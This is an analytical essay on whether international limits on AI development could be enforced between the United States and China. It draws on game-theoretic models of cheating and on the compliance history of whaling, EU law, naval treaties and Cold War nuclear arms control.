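In the middle column, the first period of punishment counts as 0.95 and the fifty-eighth as about 0.05. Punishment that goes on forever adds up to 0.95/0.05, or 19, so it cannot deter a government that would gain 20 by cheating. The other side has to make each period of punishment harsher or reduce the gain from cheating.

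In the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a government gained 1 by cheating and lost 1 from a return to racing, so *G* and *L* are both 1. With *δ* at 0.95, one period of renewed racing is not quite enough to deter cheating, but two are. If the tariff model has the same timing, the gain from cheating reaches 19 times the treaty's benefit per period at the model's ceiling, a cut of 37.19 per cent. At a cut of 5 per cent, the gain is less than twice the benefit. Making the treaty about seven times as deep therefore makes the temptation to break it, relative to its benefit, more than ten times as large.

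### What values change, and what they don't

Values can affect every term in this calculation. A government that wants dominance above all has a large *G*. One that fears uncontrolled AI has a smaller *G*, and also a larger *L*, because the end of the agreement would bring that danger closer.

The two governments' values do not have to match, however. Each has its own *G*, *L* and *δ*, and a limit can hold if neither would be better off overall by cheating. Two governments that hate each other could keep a limit if each would gain 3 by cheating and expected at least four periods of punishment. The same threat would not be enough for two friendly democracies that would each gain 20, so they would have to rely on their friendship.

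In most cases, the enforcement view does require both sides to value the agreement. When the only punishment is a return to racing, *L* is what restraint was worth to the cheater. A shared aversion to the race would therefore give both sides something to lose. A government that never minded the race has an *L* of zero, so the other side has to find a punishment unconnected with AI, such as a trade sanction, to deter it.

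A leader's patience probably depends more on political circumstances than on character. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, lists unstable governments, elections and sudden domestic pressure to break a promise among the reasons leaders give less weight to the future. Suppose a government has a *δ* of 0.95 but expects a 10 per cent chance each year that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons. Its effective *δ* is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the largest gain that endless punishment can deter falls from 19 to about 6. The form of government might also matter, but it is unclear which way, since an American president's successor may abandon a deal, while a Chinese leader faces less opposition at home to breaking one.

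Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have inspired more cooperation and compliance than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution put together. Such changes give states less reason to cheat. If scientists convinced two rival governments that nobody could control a certain kind of AI, that could do more for a slowdown than any sanction. But governments know much less about how to change ideas than about how to threaten each other.

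### Who would do the punishing

No world court could force the United States or China to obey an AI treaty. On the enforcement view, none is needed, because the injured party can punish the cheater itself. It can stop complying too, impose trade sanctions, withhold a loan or a transfer of technology, or shut the cheater out of other agreements. During Henry Kissinger's years in office, the United States and the Soviet Union linked good behaviour on one subject to concessions on another. Downs and colleagues suspected that decentralised arrangements like these might be the most effective kind.

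The punishment has to take away at least as much as the cheater gained. It doesn't have to resemble the offence or compensate the victim, and Downs and colleagues write that fairness and justice "must take a back seat". Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to Beijing and does 4 worth of damage to Washington. A penalty of 4 would compensate Washington but leave Beijing 6 ahead.

A government can threaten to withdraw only what it is still providing. This is a problem for Amodei's proposal to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on chips. If Washington withholds advanced chips whatever Beijing does, it cannot punish a breach by cutting them off. It could promise some chips in return for compliance and threaten to stop supplying them, but supplying them would reduce the lead the controls are meant to protect.

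Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that people in his field worried too much about catching cheats and too little about what to do next. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?", which is the subject of Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

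Iklé warned that a cheater might find ways to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. He also expected them to be hard to sustain, because the injured country may not want to endanger its other policies. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly.

Iklé also distinguished between restoring the military situation that would have existed without the treaty and going further to punish the cheater. He considered restoration a weak deterrent, because a cheater who escapes detection gains an advantage and one who is caught may be no worse off than if there had never been a treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment requires what he called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must spend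 more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. According to Roberts, Iklé was pessimistic about whether this would work in the Cold War.

Restoration deters cheating a little better than Iklé suggested. In his argument, a cheater compares being caught with never having had a treaty, but a government that valued the treaty also loses its future benefits. That loss is *L*, and it can be large for a patient government. Iklé's remark applies best to a government that signed without wanting restraint.

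His doubts about whether the injured country will act are harder to answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a return to racing hurts the punisher as much as the cheater. After cheating, the cheater can apologise and offer to start again, and the injured side will be better off accepting. A cheater who foresees this has little to fear. The problem is worse with AI, because a government that fears an uncontrolled race would be threatening to start one. Its threat would be more believable if the punishment did it little harm, or if its legislature had passed a law making the punishment automatic.

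Doubt about whether punishment will follow greatly weakens deterrence. With *δ* at 0.95 and *L* at 1, it took 15 periods of punishment to deter a cheater who would gain 10. If the cheater sees only an even chance of punishment, the expected loss from endless punishment falls from 19 to 9.5, so no length of punishment is enough. With the same doubt, deterring a cheater who would gain 3 takes 8 periods instead of 4.

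Very harsh punishments are risky because the evidence of a breach may be wrong. If both sides promise to abandon an agreement for ever at the first sign of cheating, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the agreement has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years even if nobody cheats. Downs recommends requiring more evidence before punishing, and then punishing more heavily. Politicians may find this hard, because their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations while they wait for better evidence.

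Leaders may also prefer weak penalties because they expect to want an exception themselves. Downs gives this as one explanation for GATT's feeble enforcement. Governments knew that free trade would usually help them politically, but that in a severe recession they might badly want to protect some industry. They therefore set penalties high enough to discourage frequent cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. An American or Chinese leader who could imagine needing a more powerful model in a war might want the same freedom under an AI agreement, where it would be much more dangerous than in trade.

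### Patience and hard bargaining

A government that cares about the future has more to lose from punishment, so it is less likely to cheat on an agreement. But Fearon showed that this patience can also make it harder for two governments to agree on terms in the first place. If both expect a deal to last for decades, even slightly better terms are worth a lot, so each has more reason to hold out for them.

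In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. Each holds out, though the delay hurts both, until one gives in. They then enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they have to enforce the deal. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse one, and leaders discount future benefits by 10 per cent a year. The states then reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average delay is one year. The same formula gives an average delay of two years with a discount rate of 5 per cent, and ten years with a rate of 1 per cent. In the earlier illustration, a similar increase in patience, from a *δ* of 0.90 to 0.99, meant that endless punishment could deter gains of up to 99, rather than 9.

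These delays come from the least efficient outcome of the model, and Fearon notes that other outcomes are quicker. The model also allows only two deals, which is a severe simplification. Real negotiators can agree on something in between, and in some bargaining models they do so immediately. Fearon's result is more useful as an explanation of why patient states sometimes get stuck than as a forecast of how long they will take to agree.

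World trade talks give it some support. In the 1960s, negotiators made the concessions that completed one round only when the US government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Fearon also quotes John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, who wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, and that this advantage "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but Moscow would have to give in first. Anthropic's argument for negotiating with China from a large lead is similar, and it carries a similar risk, because a government that expects a better deal next year has a reason not to accept one now.

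Fearon used this history to criticise Downs and colleagues. If governments made shallow treaties only because they could not enforce deep ones, their leaders should have been unhappy and looking for better ways to enforce them. Downs and his co-authors did not show that this was true of the superpowers' leaders. Fearon thinks disagreement over terms was the greater obstacle in the early Cold War, though he grants that the difficulty of monitoring also mattered. Shallow treaties are therefore weaker evidence for the enforcement view than they first appear.

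Fearon points out that studies of negotiations tend to underestimate the enforcement problem, because states that expect every deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously. They may avoid talks, sign something vague, or discuss how to make monitoring possible. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 looks like a mixture of the last two, and in their July letter, the employees asked for the tools to make a slowdown possible. Both fit the view that enforcement is the main obstacle, but governments that did not want a slowdown could also have produced a vague text.

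The length of an agreement involves a similar trade-off. Fearon finds that states should settle more quickly when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived, because they gain less by holding out. A one-year AI slowdown should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit, but it could also be harder to enforce. Suppose that a side gains 3 by cheating on a twelve-month pause, that it loses 1 for each month the other side abandons restraint, and that the other side reacts a month after the breach. A side that cheats in the tenth month or later loses at most 2, so it benefits overall. If both sides foresee this, each has a reason to cheat even earlier. Fearon considers such unravelling a minor problem in practice, since it depends on both sides being certain when the agreement will end. His argument is more reassuring for a pause that lasts until researchers solve a particular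 safety problem than for one with a fixed end date.

All these calculations assume that the injured side can still punish the cheater after the breach. But Fearon notes that in a civil war, a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state may leave its opponents too weak to retaliate. States face the same problem when cheating shifts the future balance of power, and a promise to answer each breach in kind may then deter nobody. In Fearon's model, the gain from cheating depends on how long the other side takes to notice and respond. If the gain is moderate, a patient government can tolerate a slow response. But if a few months of secret progress in AI could give one country a lasting military advantage, resuming the race would come too late, and the injured country would need a way to act before the advantage became permanent.

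## The view that restraint needs openness, negotiation and aid

The central problem in the enforcement view is a government that cheats on purpose. Downs and his co-authors were answering scholars of the managerial view, who think such governments are rare and that threats do little to fix unclear rules or lack of capacity.

Abram Chayes, who taught law at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, made the best-known case for this view in *On Compliance* (1993). The lawyer Louis Henkin had written that almost all nations observe almost all their obligations almost all of the time. People often repeated this without evidence, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that anyone could supply it. They saw no clear way, for example, to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They thought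 the opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, was equally impossible to prove. They therefore took as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply, because they found this more useful for people who draft treaties and have to make them work.

### Why governments usually comply

Decisions take time and staff, so governments do not constantly reassess whether a treaty still serves their interests. Once it is in force, officials follow it routinely, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the other officials. Chayes and Chayes allow an exception when there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Under a limit on AI, that could happen every few months, because each new research result would give someone in government a reason to reconsider the treaty.

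States also don't have to sign treaties that go against their interests, and long negotiations can change what they take those interests to be. Before the ozone talks of the 1980s, the US State Department cleared its position with nine other official bodies, including NASA. Consulting this widely brings out objections early. Some negotiators may also have to run the agreement later. For much of GATT's first decade, its meetings resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have found breaches personally embarrassing. The AI clause that the United States and China announced in September 2026 had little preparation of this kind.

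Finally, governments accept that treaties bind them. The evidence is indirect, since foreign ministries would hardly spend years arguing over wording they expected to constrain nobody. Chayes and Chayes illustrate the point with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Without it, Moscow could lawfully have built a missile defence, and Washington would have responded with its own or a similar move. Building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. An enforcement theorist could accept this argument, because it means that an act provokes a harsher response when it breaks a promise.

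### Breaches without cheating

Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes choose vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones. More detail helps only up to a point, because precise rules create loopholes and only a few experts may understand very long treaties. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons was the size of a telephone book, while the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was two or three pages long.

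In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the ABM Treaty. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against secret internal rules and concluded that the devices were too weak or otherwise too limited to count as missile-defence components. Outsiders could not always see those limits. Chayes and Chayes think the lawyers were conscientious, but doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A ban on automated AI research could lead to similar disputes. If a system writes most of a company's code, the company and a foreign inspector might sincerely disagree about whether it is an assistant to the researchers or automation.

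Some governments lack the capacity to comply. Any state can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but a promise about private companies is harder to keep because the government has to pass laws, write regulations and find inspectors who understand the industry. The United States and West Germany both controlled nuclear exports, yet Iraq's secret weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in both countries. The US government could likewise accept a cap on AI training in good faith and fail to notice that a company had exceeded it.

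Compliance can also take time. START gave the two sides seven years to make their reductions, so a count of weapons in the second year would have been little evidence of whether they were complying. That kind of patience is hard to reconcile with an AI pause meant to last only a year.

### Reports, reviews, aid and new rules

The managerial remedies address these causes. States report on what they have done, and the other parties and the treaty's officials examine the reports and ask for explanations. If the parties disagree about what a rule means, they can take the question to a joint commission, a mediator or a court. If a state lacks money or expertise, the others can provide it, as members of the ozone treaty did for poorer countries. Chayes and Chayes developed this programme in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), where they criticised the usual search for treaties with "teeth". They argued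 that sanctions are too costly and too hard to organise to enforce treaties reliably.

Aid would be awkward in an AI agreement. Neither the United States nor China is short of money or engineers, and help that made a laboratory's models more reliable might also make them more capable. Sharing methods for testing models seems less risky, and the US Treasury Secretary expected the two countries to compare their methods.

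The parties also need a way to change the rules. Formal amendments are slow, because governments have to ratify them and a dissatisfied party can block them. Some treaties therefore let an official body interpret the text. The International Monetary Fund's board used this power to decide that the fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. Other treaties put technical matters in an annex that the members can alter by vote. An AI treaty could put its limit on computing power in such an annex. With only two parties, however, a vote would be no easier to win than an amendment, since both would have to agree, and the side that benefited from an outdated limit could refuse to change it.

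### How much compliance is enough

Chayes and Chayes argued that treaties need only an "acceptable level" of compliance. They compared treaties to speed limits on American interstate highways, where drivers at the time averaged perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police seemed comfortable with this. The parties to a treaty settle the acceptable level politically, since no formula gives it, and it depends on how much they rely on each other's performance.

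They thought states become stricter when a breach threatens to destroy the whole arrangement. Members of the treaty on trade in endangered species usually tolerated some non-compliance, but they were stricter about the ivory trade, which they banned in 1989 because East Africa's elephants were declining. Japan had a legal right to opt out, and the ban would have meant little without so large a buyer. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, other members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto, and Japan accepted the ban.

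Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that a speed limit can slow some drivers even when many others break it. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months, though many of them came from other states. The old limit had probably restrained some drivers. Governments can also comply perfectly with a standard that has no effect, especially since they choose which standards to accept.

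Chayes and Chayes acknowledged this problem in a footnote on whaling. They wrote that members of the International Whaling Commission had complied fully with its quotas, but that whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. In 1958, for example, the five main whaling nations were discussing how to divide an Antarctic limit of 15,000 units, although the commission's scientists had suggested 10,000. The units were based on how much oil each species yields. Raustiala observes that for most of their history the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway.

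How much compliance an AI limit needs depends on how capabilities grow. If a model trained with 5 per cent too much computing power is only slightly better, the parties could tolerate small excesses, much as the police tolerate a driver doing 60 in a 55 zone. But if one secret project could produce a system that does all of a laboratory's research, compliance by 99 laboratories out of 100 would not be enough.

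### What the parties need to have in common

This approach requires the parties to want the agreement to work. Otherwise they will use vague rules as cover and ask for aid they do not need. They do not have to hold the same political beliefs, though. A communist official and a liberal one can both follow routines, read reports and argue about the meaning of a clause. Chayes and Chayes thought the Western principle of government under law gives treaties some extra support, but added that it is not clear democracies are more law-abiding.

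Openness is most promising in an assurance game, where only distrust stops two governments from holding back. Washington should then hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose Washington initially puts that probability at 40 per cent. Inspectors always clear China if it is complying, but they miss three in ten cases of cheating. In 100 such situations, China complies in 40 and gets a clean report in all of them. It cheats in the other 60 and gets a clean report in 18. After one clean report, the probability that China is complying is therefore 40/58, or 69 per cent. If Washington expects this behaviour to continue, it should hold back.

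Two clean reports would raise the figure to 88 per cent, and a third would raise it to 96 per cent, which would be enough even if Washington feared a Chinese victory so much that it required 91. Inspectors can therefore provide the extra evidence that hostile values make necessary. But the calculation optimistically assumes that the reports are independent. If one team of inspectors misses a secret data centre, the next team probably will too.

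The Cold War provides mixed evidence on whether enemies can manage a treaty in this way. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Antonia Chayes (2006), one of the founders of the managerial view, describes verification as a way to deter violators and reassure those who comply. She had read the classified minutes of the commission where American and Soviet officials discussed suspected breaches. She found "little cooperation and much finger pointing" in the Reagan years, though she thought the continuing dialogue was valuable in itself. The two sides committed few violations, but she conceded that deterrence came far more from the nuclear weapons themselves than from verification.

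### A deliberate cheat

Chayes and Chayes accepted that states sometimes break treaties on purpose, and that some sign human rights treaties without meaning to keep them. They thought openness could deal with most such cases too. A state under suspicion has to explain itself, and the other parties can rule out its excuses one by one. If it is cheating, it eventually faces "a stark choice" between obeying the rule and openly defying it, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

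Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Besides exposure, Moscow faced pressure from Washington, which had linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements. The ivory case also involved threats, and Japan agreed to a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

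Soviet whaling violations were harder to detect than a radar, which a satellite can photograph, because they took place on ships in distant oceans. Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed them in *Too Much Is Never Enough* from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and failed to report about 179,000 of them. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721. Chayes and Chayes wrote their footnote about full compliance before these figures became public. Their belief that wilful violations are rare has the same weakness, since nobody can count the ones that remain hidden.

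The Soviet fleet cheated to meet high production targets, which planners set without regard to how many whales were left. The cheating was not due to a lack of capacity or a misunderstanding. In the mid-1950s, Soviet delegates even supported lower catch limits at the commission's meetings while their fleet was exceeding the existing ones.

A secret Soviet report from 1961 gives the managerial view some support. It stated that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken against the rules, and predicted that international observers would end those catches. The large-scale cheating stopped when observers arrived on the factory ships in 1972, although some fleets falsified data for a few more years. The whaling commission could not fine the Soviet Union, so openness seems to have achieved most of this without a formal penalty. But the fleets also had far fewer whales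 left to hunt, and the Soviet government may have feared American trade sanctions.

Norway had first proposed observers in 1954. Soviet delegates refused to discuss them while some whaling countries were outside the convention, then asked to wait for a deal on national quotas, and then demanded that the others renegotiate that deal. At one point their commissioner said Soviet ships would accept observers only from communist countries. A government that intends to cheat can use the managerial approach's preference for consent and discussion to delay the inspections that would expose it. An AI agreement could not survive 18 years of such delay, so its inspectors would need to be in place before the limit took effect.

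Suspicion alone achieved little. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the commission knew about the Soviet cheating, though probably not how extensive it was. By 1965 the commission also had "massive evidence" that whalers were killing sperm whales below the minimum length, but it took no action (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016, *Stretching the truth*).

Japan was a democracy, but it falsified its whale catches for years, as the Soviet dictatorship did. Clapham and Ivashchenko compared Japan's reported catches in the Southern Hemisphere with the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in similar waters. From 1960 to 1971, only 2.8 per cent of the females that the Soviet fleet killed were as long as the rules required, but Japan reported that 98.1 per cent of its own were. After observers arrived, the Japanese figure fell to 9.1 per cent. Part of that fall may be because the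 commission reduced the minimum length in the same year, which gave whalers less reason to lie. But the contrast with the Soviet records is hard to explain if Japan reported honestly.

### Help and penalties in the European Union

*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) argues that management and enforcement work best together, although scholars often present them as rivals. Its evidence comes mainly from the European Union up to 2000. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, began by helping states to comply. It offered funds, published guidance on unclear rules and gave new members extra time to adjust. If it still suspected a breach, it discussed the matter informally with the government, which cleared up many misunderstandings. It could then send a formal notice, followed by a detailed legal opinion, and finally take the case to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993, the court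 has been able to impose daily fines on states that ignore its judgments.

Most disputes ended early. The table gives Tallberg's figures for four countries and for all twelve that were members before 1995.

| 1978–2000 | Formal notices | Cases sent to the court | Share sent to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 779 | 22 | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1,125 | 50 | 4.4% |
| Germany | 1,352 | 136 | 10.1% |
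| Italy | 1,970 | 396 | 20.1% |
| All twelve | 15,577 | 1,737 | 11.2% |

These figures do not show why governments gave way. Some may have needed only an explanation or more time, while others may have feared the court. The history of the fines is better evidence that penalties helped. Before fines existed, governments left a growing number of judgments unfulfilled, sometimes for many years. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed fines of up to €264,000 a day in 21 cases, and the court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete. France settled a case after ignoring a judgment for 11 years.

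The causes of the breaches also support a combined approach. The EU based its air pollution rules on German practice, so Germany had little to change. Spain faced large costs and refused to carry out the rules. In Finland, the semi-autonomous Åland Islands had their own legislative powers and delayed the country's adoption of EU rules. After the Finnish government found a way to deal with this, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. A fine might have changed Spain's decision, but Finland mainly needed a better procedure.

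Penalties that only compensate the injured side work less well. The World Trade Organization lets an injured country withdraw trade concessions roughly equal to its loss. The EU accepted such retaliation rather than lift its ban on hormone-treated beef.

EU members are democracies with independent courts and many common values, yet they received more than 15,000 formal notices. So even like-minded states break rules when compliance is burdensome or their administrations are weak. Shared values and a habit of obeying judges may help explain why they usually complied in the end. Most of the disputes also concerned matters such as late legislation, where a government had much less to gain than it might from secretly developing AI.

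The EU also has institutions that rivals would find difficult to copy. Its members rarely take each other to court because they fear retaliation and embarrassment, so they depend on an independent prosecutor, the European Commission. Citizens and companies can complain to the Commission or sue their own governments in national courts. Tallberg thinks other groups of states are unlikely to reproduce this system, partly because most governments do not want to give up so much control. The United States and China could still adopt its early stages, such as informal talks about a suspected breach before either side makes a public accusation. If those talks failed, there would be no court to settle the dispute, and each country would have to decide for itself whether the other had cheated and how to respond.

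## Do rivals keep limits on warships and nuclear arms?

From 1972 until February 2026, Washington and Moscow always had at least one treaty limiting their nuclear weapons or their defences against them, though no court had authority over either government. For much of that time they had opposed political systems and were preparing for war with each other, so their treaties are the hardest test of the claim that restraint needs shared values. Five naval powers had already agreed to limit their warships in the 1920s, with much weaker checks on compliance.

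### Battleships and cruisers

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. With a few exceptions, they agreed to build no battleships for ten years and to keep later ones to 35,000 tons. They also fixed the ratio of their battle fleets, with 5 each for Britain and the United States to Japan's 3, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. The agreement required substantial cuts, and the three largest navies scrapped old ships and abandoned others they were already building.

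Competition then moved to smaller ships. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the powers limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers. In London in 1930, they limited total cruiser tonnage as well. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the limits as 208,850 tons for Japan and 323,500 for the United States. Japan's share was 65 per cent of the American total, up from 60 per cent in battleships, but Tokyo still resented its lower status.

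No inspectors checked any of this. Governments told each other the size of their new ships, measured as "standard displacement." Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that this was the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water. No ship was ever in that condition, so a foreign navy could not tell just by looking at one whether it was too heavy.

Downs and colleagues call the treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. They give these examples of oversized ships, but not all were breaches.

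| Ship | Excess | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, American aircraft carriers | About 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000 | Disputed |
| *Atago*, Japanese cruiser | 20% above the announced size | Yes |
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 20% above the announced size | Yes |
| *Yamato*, Japanese battleship | 95% above the announced size | No, because the treaty had expired |

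The American carriers fit the managerial view fairly well. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protecting existing ships against aircraft and submarines, but it was debatable whether the clause covered ships still under conversion. The negotiators also left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it hard to judge what Japan was building on its Pacific islands.

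Italy and Japan understood the treaty limits on cruisers but built ships that exceeded them. In 1936 Italy's *Gorizia* went into dock at Gibraltar after an accident, and British experts quietly measured it and found it too heavy. According to Naval Gazing, the worst offenders on tonnage were probably Japan's *Mogami* class, which Japan declared at 8,500 tons but which came out well above 10,000. These ships carried 6-inch guns, as the London treaty required of light cruisers, in mountings that the navy could later exchange for 8-inch ones. The navy did so in 1939, after the treaties had lapsed.

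The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that Washington missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about. Japan therefore faced few consequences for cheating.

### The *Yamato*

Japan did not violate the treaty by building the *Yamato*. It gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan laid the ship's keel at Kure in November 1937. The navy had begun designing the ship while the treaty was in force, but the treaty did not prohibit design work. Japan began no new battleships during the fourteen years the treaty bound it.

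The battleship *Yamato* is better evidence about what happens when a state leaves an agreement. In early 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer. The three governments then raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, using a clause they had included in their 1936 treaty in case an outsider built bigger ships. They responded quickly by the standards of diplomacy, but battleships take years to build and Japan was already building the *Yamato*.

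The naval treaty gives the values view some support. In 1922 party politicians had considerable power in Tokyo, and by 1934 the armed forces dominated. But many Japanese officers had opposed the ratio from the start because they thought it would leave Japan too weak to fight the United States. That objection was about security interests, and a more democratic Japan might have shared it. Italy became a fascist state within a year of signing and stayed in the treaty until it ended. Italy cheated on cruisers, but so did Japan with the *Atago*, which it laid down in 1927, when party politicians were still in office.

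### The first limits on missiles

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In the Interim Agreement, known as SALT I, they froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. They reduced this to one site in 1974. If one side could block a nuclear attack, the other would want more missiles to get through, so each limit made the other easier to keep.

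The two sides checked each other with satellites, radars and other intelligence equipment, which diplomats call national technical means. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide weapons from it. This worked because an ICBM silo is large, stays in one place and takes months to build.

The freeze required little change from either side. Downs and colleagues point out that the United States was building no new ICBM launchers anyway and that the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both countries could still add missiles on submarines and improve the missiles they had. They also put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew rapidly during the freeze.

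The depth of the ABM Treaty is harder to judge. Nixon had planned twelve missile-defence sites, but in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the system, so Congress might have stopped it without a treaty. The treaty constrained the United States much more in the 1980s, when Reagan wanted a defence based in space. A limit can become deeper after governments sign it, when technology makes what it forbids more attractive. Even so, the United States did not leave until 2002.

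The two governments took suspected breaches to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva from 1973. The State Department described the commission's early cases to Congress in 1978. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from satellites, and the United States eventually cut the size of the shelters by about half. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers it had agreed to remove as new missile submarines entered service. Its delegates admitted this before the Americans raised it. They promised to finish by June and accepted an American demand that no more of the submarines begin sea trials until then. The Soviet Union kept both promises.

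This was roughly how Chayes and Chayes thought treaties should work. The two sides explained themselves and settled the matter without a public quarrel, even while they backed opposing forces in wars in the Middle East and Angola. It helped that neither had much to gain from the breaches. The commission achieved much less in the 1980s, when the disputes were more serious.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

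The most serious of those disputes concerned a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which was farther inland than the ABM Treaty allowed. American satellites found it in 1983, and Reagan reported it to Congress as a probable violation in January 1984. Moscow denied the violation and accused Washington of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain.

The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in September 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards. Two years later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Americans that Moscow would dismantle the radar without conditions. In October 1989 he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a violation. Demolition began the following year.

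Former Soviet officials later said that the radar was meant to cover a gap in the early-warning network, and that a lawful site in the far north would have meant building on permafrost at much greater expense. The officials who chose Krasnoyarsk knew that the site conflicted with the treaty. The radar was probably never intended as the start of a national missile defence, which some in Washington had feared. But the breach was still deliberate, and neither clearer rules nor technical aid would have prevented it.

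The United States had six years to get a result without losing anything important, because the radar never came into operation and could not alone have protected the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads. The Reagan administration held up a new treaty on strategic weapons over the violation, but kept the ABM Treaty in the meantime. It is hard to tell how much this pressure achieved, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations for reasons of his own, and an older Soviet leadership might have finished the radar.

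### SALT II, which never came into force

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never came into force.

The United States and the Soviet Union largely observed the SALT II treaty, although it never entered into force. Reagan had called it "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but in 1982 he said that the United States would do nothing to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Both navies retired older submarines as new ones arrived. One argument in Washington for staying within the limits was that the Soviet Union could build extra missiles faster than the United States could.

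There were exceptions. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers and never cut them to 2,250, arguing that an unratified treaty did not require it to. Washington also accused it of testing a second new type of ICBM when the treaty allowed only one, and of encoding the signals from test flights so that the Americans could not read them. Reagan cited these breaches as a reason for abandoning the limits, and in November 1986 the United States exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

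Enemies who had just gone through one of the worst periods of the Cold War thus kept to most of SALT II, although it did not legally bind them. Downs and colleagues would reply that its limits were easy to keep. SALT II allowed the number of ICBMs with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent between signing and 1985. Each side's total of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles that bombers could carry, could rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the limits and what both sides were planning to build.

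SALT II probably did constrain the Soviet Union in one respect. It limited the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, to ten warheads, and Moscow kept to that limit although the missile was powerful enough to carry many more. A ban on something that neither side has started building can matter a good deal, but nobody can know how many more warheads would have existed without this one.

### Inspectors and deep cuts

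Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to much more in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. They banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

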